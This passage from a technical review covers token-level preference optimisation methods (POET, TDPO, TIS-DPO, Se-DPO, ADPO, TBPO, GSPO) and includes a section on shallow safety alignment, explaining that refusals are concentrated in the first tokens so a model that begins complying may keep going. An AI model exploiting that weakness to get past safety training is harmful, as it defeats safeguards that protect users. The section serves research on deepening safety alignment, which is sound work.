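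Methods that emphasise early tokens but leave the lengths unequal did much worse. D²PO, which shrinks each token's weight by 2% per position so that tokens beyond the 200th hardly count, scored 15.1%. Keeping the first 25%, 50% or 75% of each response gave scores of 14.1%, 17.2% and 16.2%. Cutting both responses to equal length before applying the same percentages raised the scores to 23.5%, 24.9% and 26.7%. For DPO, most of the benefit therefore seems to come from equal lengths.

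SimPO is a better test of the prefix explanation because it already divides by length. SamPO did not help it (19.6% against 20.0% without it), while POET raised it to 24.2%, with longer answers and a higher raw win rate. Length bias in the sum can't explain POET's gain. But proportional cuts made SimPO worse at every percentage, which counts against the idea that early tokens simply need more weight. Perhaps the tail of the longer response is mostly noise. An earlier method, LD-DPO, reduces the weight of the part beyond the shared length, according to *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025), while POET removes that part.

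POET improved Llama 3 Instruct's length-controlled win rate but lowered its raw win rate by about 5 points and its Arena-Hard score by about 7. Xiao and colleagues attribute the lower raw win rates to the judge's bias towards long answers. Other length corrections produce the same pattern on AlpacaEval 2. In *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026), a Llama 3 8B Instruct model trained with SimPO instead of DPO wrote answers 8% shorter, although no responses had been cut. Its length-controlled win rate was higher (44.0% against 41.8%) and its raw win rate lower (37.7% against 39.5%). The Arena-Hard drop is less clearly due to this bias, because the shorter answers to technical questions may actually have been worse.

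Xiao and colleagues suggest that POET works best when truncated responses keep the same ranking as the full ones. Using POET with SimPO on Llama 3 8B lowered the score by 2.8 points on the dataset with 93.8% consistency and raised it by 2.0 and 2.9 points on datasets with 98.5% and 98.9%. But the study's largest gain came with Mistral Base, whose training data had the lowest consistency, 91.4%. Consistency may matter among similar datasets, but it does not explain the overall pattern.

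The POET paper also acknowledges that the method may not suit tasks such as mathematics, where the final answer can decide which response is labelled as preferred. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, adding POET to DPO lowered the accuracy of both Llama 3 models by 2 to 2.5 points and raised that of the Mistral and Gemma models by 1 to 3 points.

### Training on the first half of a response

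In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested a more drastic cut. They kept only the first part of every response, measured as a percentage of its length, and trained both reward models and DPO models on what remained. They evaluated the reward models on RewardBench, which tests whether a model gives the better of two complete responses a higher score, and the DPO models on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge.

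| Training data and measure | Full | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, reward model accuracy (%) | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback, reward model accuracy (%) | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow, reward model accuracy (%) | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| SHP (human-written), reward model accuracy (%) | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |
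| Skywork, DPO length-controlled win rate (%) | 24.9 | 25.2 | 24.9 | 23.5 | 21.1 |

Training on the first 40 or 50% of the tokens gives most results about as good as training on all of them. The researchers call this a shallow preference signal, but the information DPO needed was not confined to the first few words. Full training raised the DPO model's win rate by 3.5 points from 21.5%, while training on the first quarter of each response, or 75 tokens of a 300-token response, did not raise it at all.

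The results also don't show that openings are special. If one response is clearer or more accurate throughout, any half of it might be enough to show that it is better, but the experiments did not include second halves or random halves. SamPO's success with random tokens suggests that the signal is at least partly spread across the response. The totals also combine large changes in opposite directions. With 40% of the Skywork data, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. It is hard to see why removing the end of a solution should make a reward model so much better at judging reasoning.

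The first half of the response was also sufficient on the SHP dataset, where people wrote the responses and provided the preference labels. Using only the first quarter lowered performance by only 3 points. This addresses another objection, that the pattern could be an artifact of model-written text. Language models wrote the responses in the other datasets, and a model's later tokens tend to follow predictably from its earlier ones.

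How much an opening reveals also depends on the answer's format. Qi, Qiu and colleagues illustrate their idea with two answers to the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. One begins with the correct choice and the other with the wrong one, so the first sentence is enough to tell which answer is better. If both had worked through the digits before giving a conclusion, their openings might have been identical.

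### Where training changes the model

The same study compared a DPO-trained Llama 3 8B with its reference model by estimating the KL divergence between their next-token distributions at each position of the text generated for 1,000 instructions. In the workshop version by Qi, Qiu and colleagues, a plot over 500 tokens shows that the divergence starts high, at no more than about 0.35, and then falls considerably.

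This is roughly how a well-trained model should behave if early choices settle the reward. Once the remaining tokens can no longer change the reward much, their advantages are near zero and the optimal policy stays close to the reference model. Another, simpler explanation is that both models condition on the same preceding text, and the longer that text is, the more it constrains the next token.

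In a second experiment, the DPO model wrote the first t tokens and the reference model wrote the rest. For a given total divergence, this produced a higher reward than blending the two models' distributions throughout the response. Much of the improvement, as measured by the reward model, therefore came from the opening. Qi, Qiu and colleagues still warn against training on shortened data, which they think improves benchmark results but may move models further from what people value.

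### Shallow safety training

Research on safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, had already found a stronger version of this pattern. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and Gemma chat models with the base models they were trained from and found that their token distributions differed mostly over the first few tokens. The chat models also opened their refusals in nearly fixed ways. Llama 2 7B Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of responses to a set of 330 harmful requests.

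A refusal opening is almost enough by itself to prevent a harmful answer. The Llama 2 7B base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made its responses begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. Base models have already learned how a refusal continues, so training can make a model look safe by changing only how its responses begin. But a model trained this way may not stop once it has begun to comply.

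Qi, Panda and colleagues trace this to the training data. People rarely write examples in which a response starts to comply and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a bad opening, so it is rarely trained to recover from one. Adding examples that begin with a harmful answer and then change to a refusal increased the difference from the base model at later positions and often made the model more robust.

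Later work offers two mathematical explanations. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, considers training that minimises expected harm plus a KL penalty. Let H_t be the expected harm of the finished response after t tokens, with the current policy writing the rest. The contribution of position t to the gradient of expected harm is

E[ Cov( H_t, ∇ log π(y_t | prefix) ) ]

where the covariance is taken over the possible next tokens and the average over prefixes. If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero. This is the case after a firm refusal, when harm is near zero whatever comes next, and also after a response has already done its harm. Beyond the point where early tokens have fixed the outcome, the gradient vanishes, so shallow training is optimal for this objective. More data or longer runs would not deepen it.

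The result also weakens the objection to weighting all tokens equally. An algorithm like GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, but over many samples the updates cancel wherever the choice of token makes no difference. The proof applies to responses sampled from the policy, as in RLHF. It applies to DPO on stored pairs only to the extent that DPO reaches the same optimum.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives an explanation that does apply to stored responses. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already assigns high probability to the words that follow, and tokens with probabilities near 1 have small gradients. The formal result assumes probabilities near 1, but in the paper's measurements on two Llama models, later tokens had probabilities of around 0.5. At that level, the bound is too loose to guarantee that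 the gradients weaken at all. The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect in real training remains an empirical question.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, attribute the pattern to unfinished training. On harmful requests, the divergence between the aligned and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 1.8 at early positions to 0.5 at later ones. They look for tokens that still have a higher probability under the base model than under the aligned model, and train the aligned model further to suppress them. This reduced the success rate of adversarial tests by 48 to 98%. The practical result is impressive, but the diagnosis is doubtful. Any two different distributions each give some tokens a higher probability than the other does, so finding such tokens is not a sign of incomplete learning. Most of the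 tokens they found were punctuation and formatting.

Divergence by position is also an imperfect measure of depth. A network uses the same weights at every position, so training the opening also changes its predictions for later tokens. Young proves that, beyond the point where harm is determined, these side effects are unrelated to harm. A model could therefore differ from its base model late in a response without being any better at recovering. Measuring how often the model recovers from bad prefixes of different lengths would be more informative.

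### Too little weight or too much

The work on POET suggests that early tokens should have more influence on training, while the work on safety suggests that they already have too much. These positions are compatible because they concern different situations. Putting more emphasis on the opening can help a model choose a good one, but it cannot teach the model what to do after a bad one. Cutting off the ends of responses may even remove examples where a bad opening is corrected later.

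Safety data illustrate the first point. Xiao and colleagues trained models on pairs in which the safer response was the chosen one. On 500 harmful instructions, POET raised the share of safe responses from 45.2% to 82.1% for Mistral and from 78.3% to 87.3% for Llama 3. Refusals and compliant answers usually differ from the first words, so safety is a favourable case for POET. Equal lengths may also have contributed to the gains, and the safety test could not rule this out because it did not include SamPO. The models also chose their own openings, so the test did not measure whether they could recover from a bad one.

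To encourage recovery, Young proposes a penalty at every position for failing to turn back from a bad prefix. Where the outcome is already settled, the best response to the penalty is to turn back with probability σ(log[p_0 / (1 − p_0)] + b), where p_0 is the base model's probability of turning back and b is the strength of the penalty at that position. With b = 5, the probability rises from 1% to 60%. The penalty also moves the model further from the base model, which could harm fluency or knowledge, and changing course in the middle of an ordinary answer is not always desirable.

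Models may already have much of the information they need to stop a bad response partway through. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of responses and examined the model's internal activations there. Harmful and harmless responses became easier to tell apart from these activations as the text grew longer, even though the model had kept writing. This suggests that models lack a link between recognising a bad response and stopping it.

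*ShallowDefend* (2026) accepts that training acts on a few early positions, and it changes what the model writes there. The model first writes a short safety assessment and then a decision that governs the rest of the response. The divergence between models with and without safety training is spread over the assessment, peaks around the decision and fades afterwards. The change still comes early, but it no longer depends on a stock refusal phrase.

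Neither approach determines how much weight each token should have in ordinary preference training. Position is a rough guide, because the word that matters most in a response can be the first or the last. Some methods instead try to learn the weights from the text itself.

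## Training objectives that assign preferences to tokens

There are two main ways to apply a whole-response preference label to individual tokens. The first keeps DPO's model of how labellers choose and changes only how much each token counts. The second makes the stronger assumption that the preference holds at every position in the response, and builds a new loss on it. By contrast, Alibaba's Qwen team moved part of the reinforcement learning update from single tokens to the whole response.

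### Weighting tokens under one label

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, started from an observation about DPO. During training, the policy moves away from the reference model faster on rejected responses than on chosen ones. Their method, TDPO, measures this movement at every prefix of a response and adds it up:

D(y) = Σ_t KL( π_ref(· | h_t) ‖ π(· | h_t) )

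The difference between the two responses then enters the DPO loss:

L_TDPO = −E log σ( M − α [β D(y_r) − β D(y_c)] )

M is DPO's margin. The first version sets α to 1. The second uses 0.5 and blocks the gradient through D(y_c), because training would otherwise push the policy further from the reference model on chosen responses. Each KL term covers the whole vocabulary, so the loss also depends on tokens that appear in neither response. The terms are averages over the reference model's distribution, so they are large when the policy gives very low probability to tokens that the reference model would often choose. TDPO therefore controls drift from the reference model at each token, but it doesn't identify which tokens led to the preference label.

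Zeng and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. Compared with DPO, the second version of TDPO raised accuracy, measured against the test set's chosen responses, from 59.4% to 67.3%. It also raised the entropy of sampled responses, a sign of variety, from 3.2 to 4.9. Other teams found much smaller gains. *TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reported that GPT-4 preferred TDPO's answers to DPO's in only 51 to 53% of comparisons, and a test in *TGDPO* (2025) found the two methods very close. In *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), TDPO and DPO were both among the methods with low entropy.

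Liu and colleagues went after the importance of tokens directly. They argue that DPO would work best on data in which every token of a response had the same expected reward, and they weight the tokens of real data to make up for the difference. Their loss, TIS-DPO, is

L_TIS-DPO = −E log σ( β Σ w_t s_t over the chosen response − β Σ w_t s_t over the rejected response − η )

where s_t is a token's log-ratio, w_t its weight, and η a weighted version of TDPO's KL difference, which had little effect on the results. In the best-performing variant, two helper models supply the weights. DPO trains one on the original pairs and the other on the same pairs with the labels swapped. If the first helper gives a token a much higher probability than the second does, the token is probably good. The method limits the log of that probability ratio to between −0.5 and 1.5. It then takes the exponential of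 the result for chosen responses, and of its negative for rejected ones.

When Llama 2 7B was trained on a safety dataset, 74.4% of its responses were safe after DPO and 96.7% after TIS-DPO, with no loss of helpfulness. Setting every token's weight to 1 brought the share back to 74.9%, so the weights account for nearly all of the gain. It is less clear that they work by finding the right tokens. Random weights produced only 21% safe responses, but Liu and colleagues drew them from the range −0.5 to 1.5, and a negative weight on a token in the chosen response trains the model to make that token less likely. Shuffling the estimated weights within each response would have been a fairer control. TIS-DPO also caps weights at 4.48 for chosen tokens and 1.65 for rejected ones, which may shift training towards making the chosen response more likely, regardless of which tokens receive the weight.

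The helper models require a lot of extra computation. On the same hardware, Nguyen and colleagues needed 5 hours 40 minutes for TIS-DPO and 1 hour 52 minutes for DPO. Liu and colleagues also tried a method that requires less computation, using one model for both helpers and prompting it to be either a harmless or a harmful assistant. With this method, 75.9% of responses were safe, only slightly more than with DPO.

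### Credit that changes during training

Weights from a finished helper model stay fixed while the policy changes. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, tracked which tokens had the largest implicit rewards in a DPO run on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The top tokens early in training overlapped by only 56% with those at the end. Their method therefore recomputes each token's weight, which they call credit, at every step:

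L_Se-DPO = −E log σ( β Σ c_t s_t over the chosen response − β Σ c_t s_t over the rejected response )

A tiny network sets the credit c_t from two numbers, the size of the token's implicit reward and the entropy of the reference model's prediction at that position. It uses entropy because implicit rewards fluctuate more where the reference model is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.86 between entropy and the variance of the implicit reward across checkpoints. If the noise at different positions is independent, the weights that minimise the variance of the margin for a given amount of signal are proportional to the size of the true reward divided by the variance of the noise. The credits average 1 within each response, and the first 4% of training uses ordinary DPO. The method needs no helper model, and training took only 7% longer than DPO.

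| Llama 3 8B Instruct, ArmoRM labels | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.8 | 36.2 | 8.2 |
| Credit frozen after 4% of training | 41.2 | 38.3 | 8.1 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6 | 43.3 | 6.9 |

The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 also rose, from 38.2% to 47.4%, so the 21% increase in answer length does not explain the gain. The fall on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, is a more serious concern. In a related run with labels from another ranking model, Se-DPO scored above 9 for writing and role-play but only 4.5 for reasoning, 4.6 for coding and 3.9 for mathematics. A method that finds the tokens responsible for quality should do well on the last three, because one wrong token in those subjects can ruin an answer.

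Zhao and colleagues take the weak result for frozen credit as evidence that credit must keep changing. But they froze it when training had barely begun and the implicit rewards were still close to zero. Credit taken from a fully trained DPO model, as in TIS-DPO, would have been a stronger baseline. The method also risks circularity because the credit network is trained on the same preference loss as the policy. It can reduce that loss by moving weight to tokens that already separate the pair, whether or not those tokens matter.

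### What a weight does to the target

The loss that Zhao and colleagues train conflicts with their own objective. They describe high credit as a weaker KL penalty, which lets the policy move further from the reference model at important tokens, and they define credit as c_t = β / β_t, where β_t is the strength of the penalty at token t. Solving their objective gives that token a reward of β_t s_t, plus a term that depends only on the prefix. The coefficient of s_t in the loss should therefore be β_t, or β / c_t, which falls as credit rises. In the loss they train, the coefficient is βc_t, which rises with credit.

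A larger coefficient on a token makes each update to that token larger, which is what people usually mean by giving a token more weight. It also lets a smaller log-ratio produce the same margin, so the loss reaches its minimum with the policy closer to the reference model at that token.

The two-token example shows the second effect. Suppose the first token of every response has weight 2/3 and the second has weight 4/3. With unlimited labels and β = 1, the policy then chooses C after A with probability 0.82 instead of the optimal 0.88. The intermediate values that cancelled in the DPO derivation no longer cancel when the terms have unequal weights. In a footnote, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that the normalising terms of the two responses do not cancel, and they call their loss an approximation.

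Token weights distort the optimum, but this may matter little in practice. With one label per pair, the DPO loss has no minimum at a finite margin, so the outcome depends on which token probabilities change fastest before training stops. Weights can therefore still help, but such a result supports weighting as a training heuristic more than as a theory of which tokens deserve credit.

Narrower methods use prior knowledge about the text. TAB-PO (Fodeh et al., 2026) adds an adaptive token-level barrier for structured outputs, where a few tokens can be critical. The simplest method masks frequent tokens, giving common words a weight of 0 and all others a weight of 1. This assumes that common words carry little preference information, which is often reasonable but can fail for words like "not", which is common and can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

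### A separate comparison at each position

Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, change the preference model itself. Where DPO applies the logistic function once per pair, Autoregressive DPO (ADPO) applies it at each position and then adds up the results:

L_ADPO = −E Σ_t log σ( β s_t^c − β s_t^r )

Here s_t^c and s_t^r are the log-ratios of the tokens at position t in the chosen and rejected responses. Moving the sum outside the logistic function changes when learning stops. For example, if two responses have ten tokens each, one position might have a margin of 5 while the other nine have none. The total margin is then 5, so DPO reduces its weight on the whole pair to 0.007. ADPO reduces the weight to 0.007 only at the position with the margin and keeps it at 0.5 at the other nine. ADPO therefore trains the chosen response to have a higher log-ratio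 than the rejected one at every position.

Oi and colleagues distinguish a response's token length, which is the number of tokens in it, from its feedback length, which is the number of units that the preference model compares. DPO has a feedback length of 1 whatever the token length. To get a feedback length between 1 and the token length, one can cut each response into parts, add up the log-ratios within each part, and apply the logistic function once per part. With 256 parts, for example, each part of a 300-token response has one or two tokens.

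| Parts per response | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K accuracy (%) | Llama 3 8B Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 64.4 | 40.3 |
| 2 | 64.3 | 41.0 |
| 128 | 66.7 | 45.8 |
| 256 | 68.1 | 44.6 |
| 512 | 67.3 | 44.7 |

ADPO with 256 parts also beat DPO by 1 to 2 points on GSM8K for three other models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the results varied by no more than about 0.3 points between training runs. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters improved from 88.1% to 89.2%. In the conversation tests, ADPO's best length-controlled win rate was only about a point above SimPO's 44.7%, and each win rate had a standard error of about 0.8 points.

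Finer comparisons may help because they direct the update to better-chosen tokens, or only because the update does not shrink once a few tokens have produced a wide margin. A smaller β also delays this shrinking in DPO. Oi and colleagues tested β values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 on GSM8K, and lowering β to 0.5 made DPO slightly worse with Llama 3 8B. This counts against the second explanation, although they did not test the common value of 0.1 on these tasks.

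The preference model behind the loss multiplies a response's probabilities of winning at each position to get the probability that it beats the other response. This is odd because it assigns probability to outcomes that no labeller can report. If two responses have two tokens each and equal scores throughout, each response wins with probability 0.25, and the remaining 0.5 goes to cases in which each response wins one position.

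Oi and colleagues also state that ADPO preserves the optimal policy of the KL-penalised objective. Their proof adds up the rewards of all the steps and normalises over whole responses, but their model normalises at each step. The two agree if each step's reward already includes the value of what follows, but otherwise they generally differ. In the two-token example, if the entire reward is given at the second token, the step-by-step model starts with A half the time. If the first token's reward is 1.5 for A and 1 for B, and the rest of each response's total is given at the second token, the model starts with A 62% of the time. The optimal policy starts with A 60.7% of the time in both cases, because each response's total reward is the same.

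### TBPO and the correction for different prefixes

Nguyen and colleagues criticise TDPO and TIS-DPO for keeping a preference model of whole responses and only redistributing its signal. Their alternative, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), appeared at the ICML conference in 2026. It assumes a Bradley–Terry comparison between the next tokens of the two responses:

P(y_t^c beats y_t^r) = σ( S(h_t^c, y_t^c) − S(h_t^r, y_t^r) )

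where h_t^c and h_t^r are the two prefixes and S is a score for adding a token to a prefix. In the variant TBPO-Q, the score is the total reward expected if the model adds the token and the reference model writes the rest, written Q_ref. In TBPO-A, it is the token's advantage, which is Q_ref minus the average of Q_ref over the reference model's choices at that prefix.

After the responses first differ, the comparison is between tokens that follow different texts. If the chosen response is already much better by position 50, its next token may score higher merely because of what came before. TBPO corrects for this with a state weight w_t, which depends on the two prefixes but not on the tokens being compared. In TBPO-Q it is

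w_t = Z(h_t^r) / Z(h_t^c), with Z(h) = Σ_a π_ref(a | h) exp( Q_ref(h, a) / β )

Z is larger for prefixes with better prospects. In TBPO-A the weight depends on how far the optimal policy departs from the reference model at each prefix:

w_t = exp( KL(π_ref ‖ π_opt) at h_t^r − KL(π_ref ‖ π_opt) at h_t^c )

Nobody can compute either quantity exactly for a real model, so both methods approximate. TBPO-Q trains a small network on top of the language model to predict log Z. TBPO-A substitutes the current policy for the optimal one and estimates the KL terms.

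The corrected margin at position t is

m_t = β (s_t^c − s_t^r) − β log w_t

If the chosen prefix is already better, w_t in TBPO-Q is below 1 and the correction adds to the margin, so the loss demands less from the token itself. TBPO allows a family of losses based on Bregman divergences, which measure the gap between two ratios in different ways. With the settings that Nguyen and colleagues used in their main experiments, the loss reduces to

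L_TBPO = E (1 / T) Σ_{t≤T} ( exp(−m_t) − m_t − 1 ) / 4

where T is the length of the shorter response. It behaves quite differently from DPO at wide margins. Leaving aside the factors β and 1/T, the push on a token is (1 + exp(−m_t)) / 4. At a margin of zero this equals 0.5, as in DPO. At a margin of 5 it is still 0.25, while DPO's weight has fallen to 0.007, and it never goes below 0.25. If the same response always wins, the loss has no lower bound, and only the end of training stops the margin from growing. Badly ranked tokens receive much stronger pushes, about 2.1 at a margin of −2.

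### Optimal with respect to whose continuation

Nguyen and colleagues prove that minimising their loss recovers a "token-level optimal policy", given enough model capacity and labels that follow their token-level model. The objective behind this result comes from TDPO. At each prefix, it maximises the expected advantage of the next token, minus a KL penalty, with the advantage computed for a reference model that writes everything afterwards. The solution is

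π(a | h) = π_ref(a | h) exp( Q_ref(h, a) / β ) / Z(h)

This token-level solution resembles the optimal policy for whole responses, but the whole-response policy depends on what the trained model will write later. In the two-token example, the reference model's average reward is 1 after either first token, so the token-level solution starts with A with probability 0.5, compared with 0.607 for the whole-response optimum. Nothing is left to write after the last token, so both solutions choose C after A with probability 0.88.

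At β = 1, the token-level solution achieves 90% of the possible improvement in the KL-penalised objective. At β = 0.1, the value used for TBPO, the whole-response optimum nearly always starts with A and has an average reward close to 2. The token-level solution still starts with A only half the time, and its average reward is about 1.5. If both endings after B had a reward of 1.1, the token-level solution would favour B, starting with it 73% of the time, even though the trained model could reliably get a reward of 2 after A.

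"Optimal" here means the best change to one token for a model that will otherwise continue as before. Zeng and colleagues show that pursuing this goal improves on the reference model, and repeating the procedure would improve the policy further. If the trained model became the new reference in the example, A would have an expected reward of 1.76, and the next round at β = 1 would produce a model that starts with A 68% of the time. But a single round has the short-sightedness that critics of whole-response training want to avoid, because it evaluates openings using continuations that the trained model will no longer write.

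The consequence for TDPO is surprising. Its labels are the same whole-response comparisons that DPO uses, and with unlimited labels DPO recovers the probability of 0.607. The KL terms in TDPO's first version move the minimum of the loss to 0.5. (The second version no longer follows the derivation exactly, because it changes α and blocks part of the gradient.)

Another problem with TBPO is that its dataset records only which finished response won, not which tokens were better. At every position, the loss treats the token from the winning response as the better one. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this does more than copy the label, because it creates a series of comparisons that depend on the growing prefixes. The prefixes change what the model conditions on, but they add no information about which token was better.

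Whole-response labels also don't generally follow the token-level model that the proof assumes. In a version of the example where AC is worth 4 and AD 0, and both responses that start with B are still worth 1, A has an expected reward of 2 when the reference model writes the second token. The token-level model therefore predicts that A beats B 73% of the time. But labellers see only complete responses. AC beats a response starting with B 95% of the time and AD beats one 27% of the time, so responses starting with A win 61% of comparisons on average. At β = 1, a policy trained on those labels would start with A with probability 0.61, compared with 0.73 for the solution in the theorem and 0.91 for the whole-response optimum.

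Comparing tokens at the same position is also somewhat arbitrary. If one of two otherwise identical responses begins with an extra word, every later comparison pairs a word with its neighbour. The state weight corrects for the quality of the two prefixes, but a comma in one sentence and a noun in another are still not alternatives for the same choice. ADPO aligns tokens in a similar way, but it divides both responses into the same number of parts, so it at least matches tokens by relative position.

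### TBPO's results

Nguyen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback and Llama 3 8B on a version of that dataset labeled with ArmoRM. They tested both models on six benchmarks of common sense, knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics. BPO, one of the baselines, uses the same family of losses as TBPO but compares whole responses.

| Method | Mistral 7B, average (%) | Mistral 7B, GSM8K (%) | Llama 3 8B, average (%) | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K (%) |
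|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 55.6 | 18.5 | 63.8 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 59.3 | 34.9 | 66.2 | 74.2 |
| TDPO | 58.4 | 28.7 | 67.9 | 75.1 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.7 | 34.4 | 66.8 | 75.1 |
| BPO | 58.3 | 32.9 | 65.7 | 73.2 |
| TBPO-Q | 61.0 | 39.3 | 70.4 | 78.9 |
| TBPO-A | 60.7 | 39.0 | 70.5 | 79.2 |

TBPO had the best average with both models. BPO did worse than DPO, so the choice of loss family alone cannot explain the improvement. In an experiment with Llama 3 8B, fixing the state weight at 1 removed the correction for different prefixes and gave an average of 68.4%, about halfway between DPO and TBPO-Q. The correction therefore contributes about half of the gain, and the rest comes from other features of the loss.

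One of those features is length. TBPO drops tokens beyond the length of the shorter response, as POET does, and averages over the rest. Equalising length alone produced most of POET's gain over DPO, but TBPO's baselines did not include a method that does only this. On 200 prompts from Anthropic's dialogues, TBPO produced shorter answers than the other methods and won more often. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, TBPO-A beat the dataset's preferred answer in 96% of cases, compared with 87.5% for DPO and 86.5% for the model before preference training. These high win rates suggest that the dataset's answers were easy to beat.

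MT-Bench is a more demanding test because it compares the trained models' responses directly with each other. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, TBPO-Q had a win rate of 73% against DPO, 70% against TIS-DPO and 66% against TDPO. A second judge gave slightly higher win rates. The two judges agreed on about 71% of individual comparisons but ranked the methods in the same order.

The abstract of *TokenRatio* also lists better training stability, but no experiment measures it directly, for example by comparing training runs with different random seeds. In the closest test, Nguyen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 10% of the training pairs. The average for Llama 3 8B fell to 67.5% with TBPO-Q and 67.6% with TBPO-A. Both are still above DPO trained on clean labels, but the noise removed about 70% of TBPO's advantage. They didn't train the baselines on the same noisy labels,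 so the test can't show whether TBPO tolerates errors better than the baselines do. A push that never fades would be a reason to expect TBPO to tolerate them worse.

To measure variety, they sampled five responses to each of 100 prompts and used three metrics. Predictive entropy is higher when the model spreads its probability over more tokens, Self-BLEU is lower when the samples for a prompt share fewer phrases, and Distinct-1 is the share of words in a text that are distinct. They plot the results without giving numbers. TBPO has higher entropy and Distinct-1 than DPO and a favourable Self-BLEU, while TIS-DPO has the lowest entropy and the most repetitive samples. Entropy and Self-BLEU are better evidence than Distinct-1, which tends to be higher for shorter texts because they repeat fewer common words, so part of TBPO's lead on that metric may come from its shorter answers.

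The method consistently outperforms DPO on two models and takes only about 1.4 to 1.5 times as long to train. This is a good result, and it shows that imposing comparisons on token positions can work well. The gains may not come from recovering the token-level optimum, however, because the labels do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions and the loss differs from DPO's in several other ways.

### Moving the update back to the whole response

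In reinforcement learning, the Qwen team identified a mismatch in the other direction, where the reward belongs to the whole response but the algorithm corrects each token separately. GRPO needs such corrections because training usually makes several updates with one batch of responses. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the batch. GRPO therefore multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio

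ρ_t = π(y_t | h_t) / π_old(y_t | h_t)

where π_old is the copy of the policy that wrote the response. It also clips the ratio, which stops a token from being pushed further once its probability has changed by more than about 20%.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that these ratios add noise. Importance sampling, the statistical method behind them, corrects an average over many samples, but a response has only one sampled token at each position. The errors accumulate over long responses and can make training collapse beyond recovery. Their method, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole response:

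ρ(y) = [ π(y | x) / π_old(y | x) ]^(1 / |y|)

For a group of G responses, it maximises

E (1 / G) Σ_i min( ρ(y_i) A_i, clip(ρ(y_i), 1 − ε_1, 1 + ε_2) A_i )

where A_i is the same group-based advantage as in GRPO, and ε_1 and ε_2 set the limits. The exponent 1 / |y| turns the ratio into a geometric average over the tokens. Without it, small changes at many tokens would multiply into huge ratios, and long and short responses would need different limits.

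Suppose a response has 300 tokens and a positive advantage, and an update has doubled the probability of one token while leaving the others unchanged. GRPO stops increasing that token's probability but continues to update on the other 299. GSPO uses a single ratio for the whole response, which here is 2^(1/300), or about 1.0023. This is above the Qwen team's upper limit of 1.0004, so GSPO excludes the whole response from the update. In the team's experiments, GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, yet it learned more efficiently from the same number of samples. This suggests that many of GRPO's token-level updates contributed little to learning.

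The advantage was clearest for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. After one update to a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, about 10% of the subnetworks selected for the same response had changed. Token probabilities can then jump even if the policy has hardly changed overall. GRPO could train such a model properly only with Routing Replay, an extra technique that reuses the old policy's selections. GSPO did not need it.

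GSPO still gives every token of a response the same advantage, so it does not improve credit assignment. Its success is therefore not evidence against TIS-DPO or TBPO, which address how much each token contributed to the preference label. It does show that finer-grained treatment is not automatically better, because each additional token-level quantity must be estimated from very little data.

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025), also from the Qwen team, explains when token-level updates can replace whole-response updates. The exact correction for a whole response is the product of its token ratios. If every ratio is close to 1, the product is approximately 1 plus the sum of the ratios' deviations from 1, and the gradient of an ordinary token-level objective matches that of the whole-response objective. With 300 tokens and ratios of 1.0001, the exact product is 1.0305 and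 the approximation is 1.03. With ratios of 1.01, the product is about 19.8 but the approximation is 4.

The ratios stay close to 1 when the policy has changed little since it generated the responses and the generation software assigns nearly the same probabilities as the training software. In experiments with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, a basic token-level policy gradient with a correction for software differences was the most stable method when every update used fresh responses. When batches were reused for several updates, training stayed stable only with both clipping and Routing Replay.

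## Training on prefixes the model did not write

Offline DPO and the fine-tuning that precedes it both train on stored responses rather than newly generated ones. The model learns to predict each token from a prefix in the data, a setup called teacher forcing. Exposure bias is the concern that a model trained this way will do worse when continuing its own text, because a mistake or an unusual phrase can lead to a prefix unlike any in the data.

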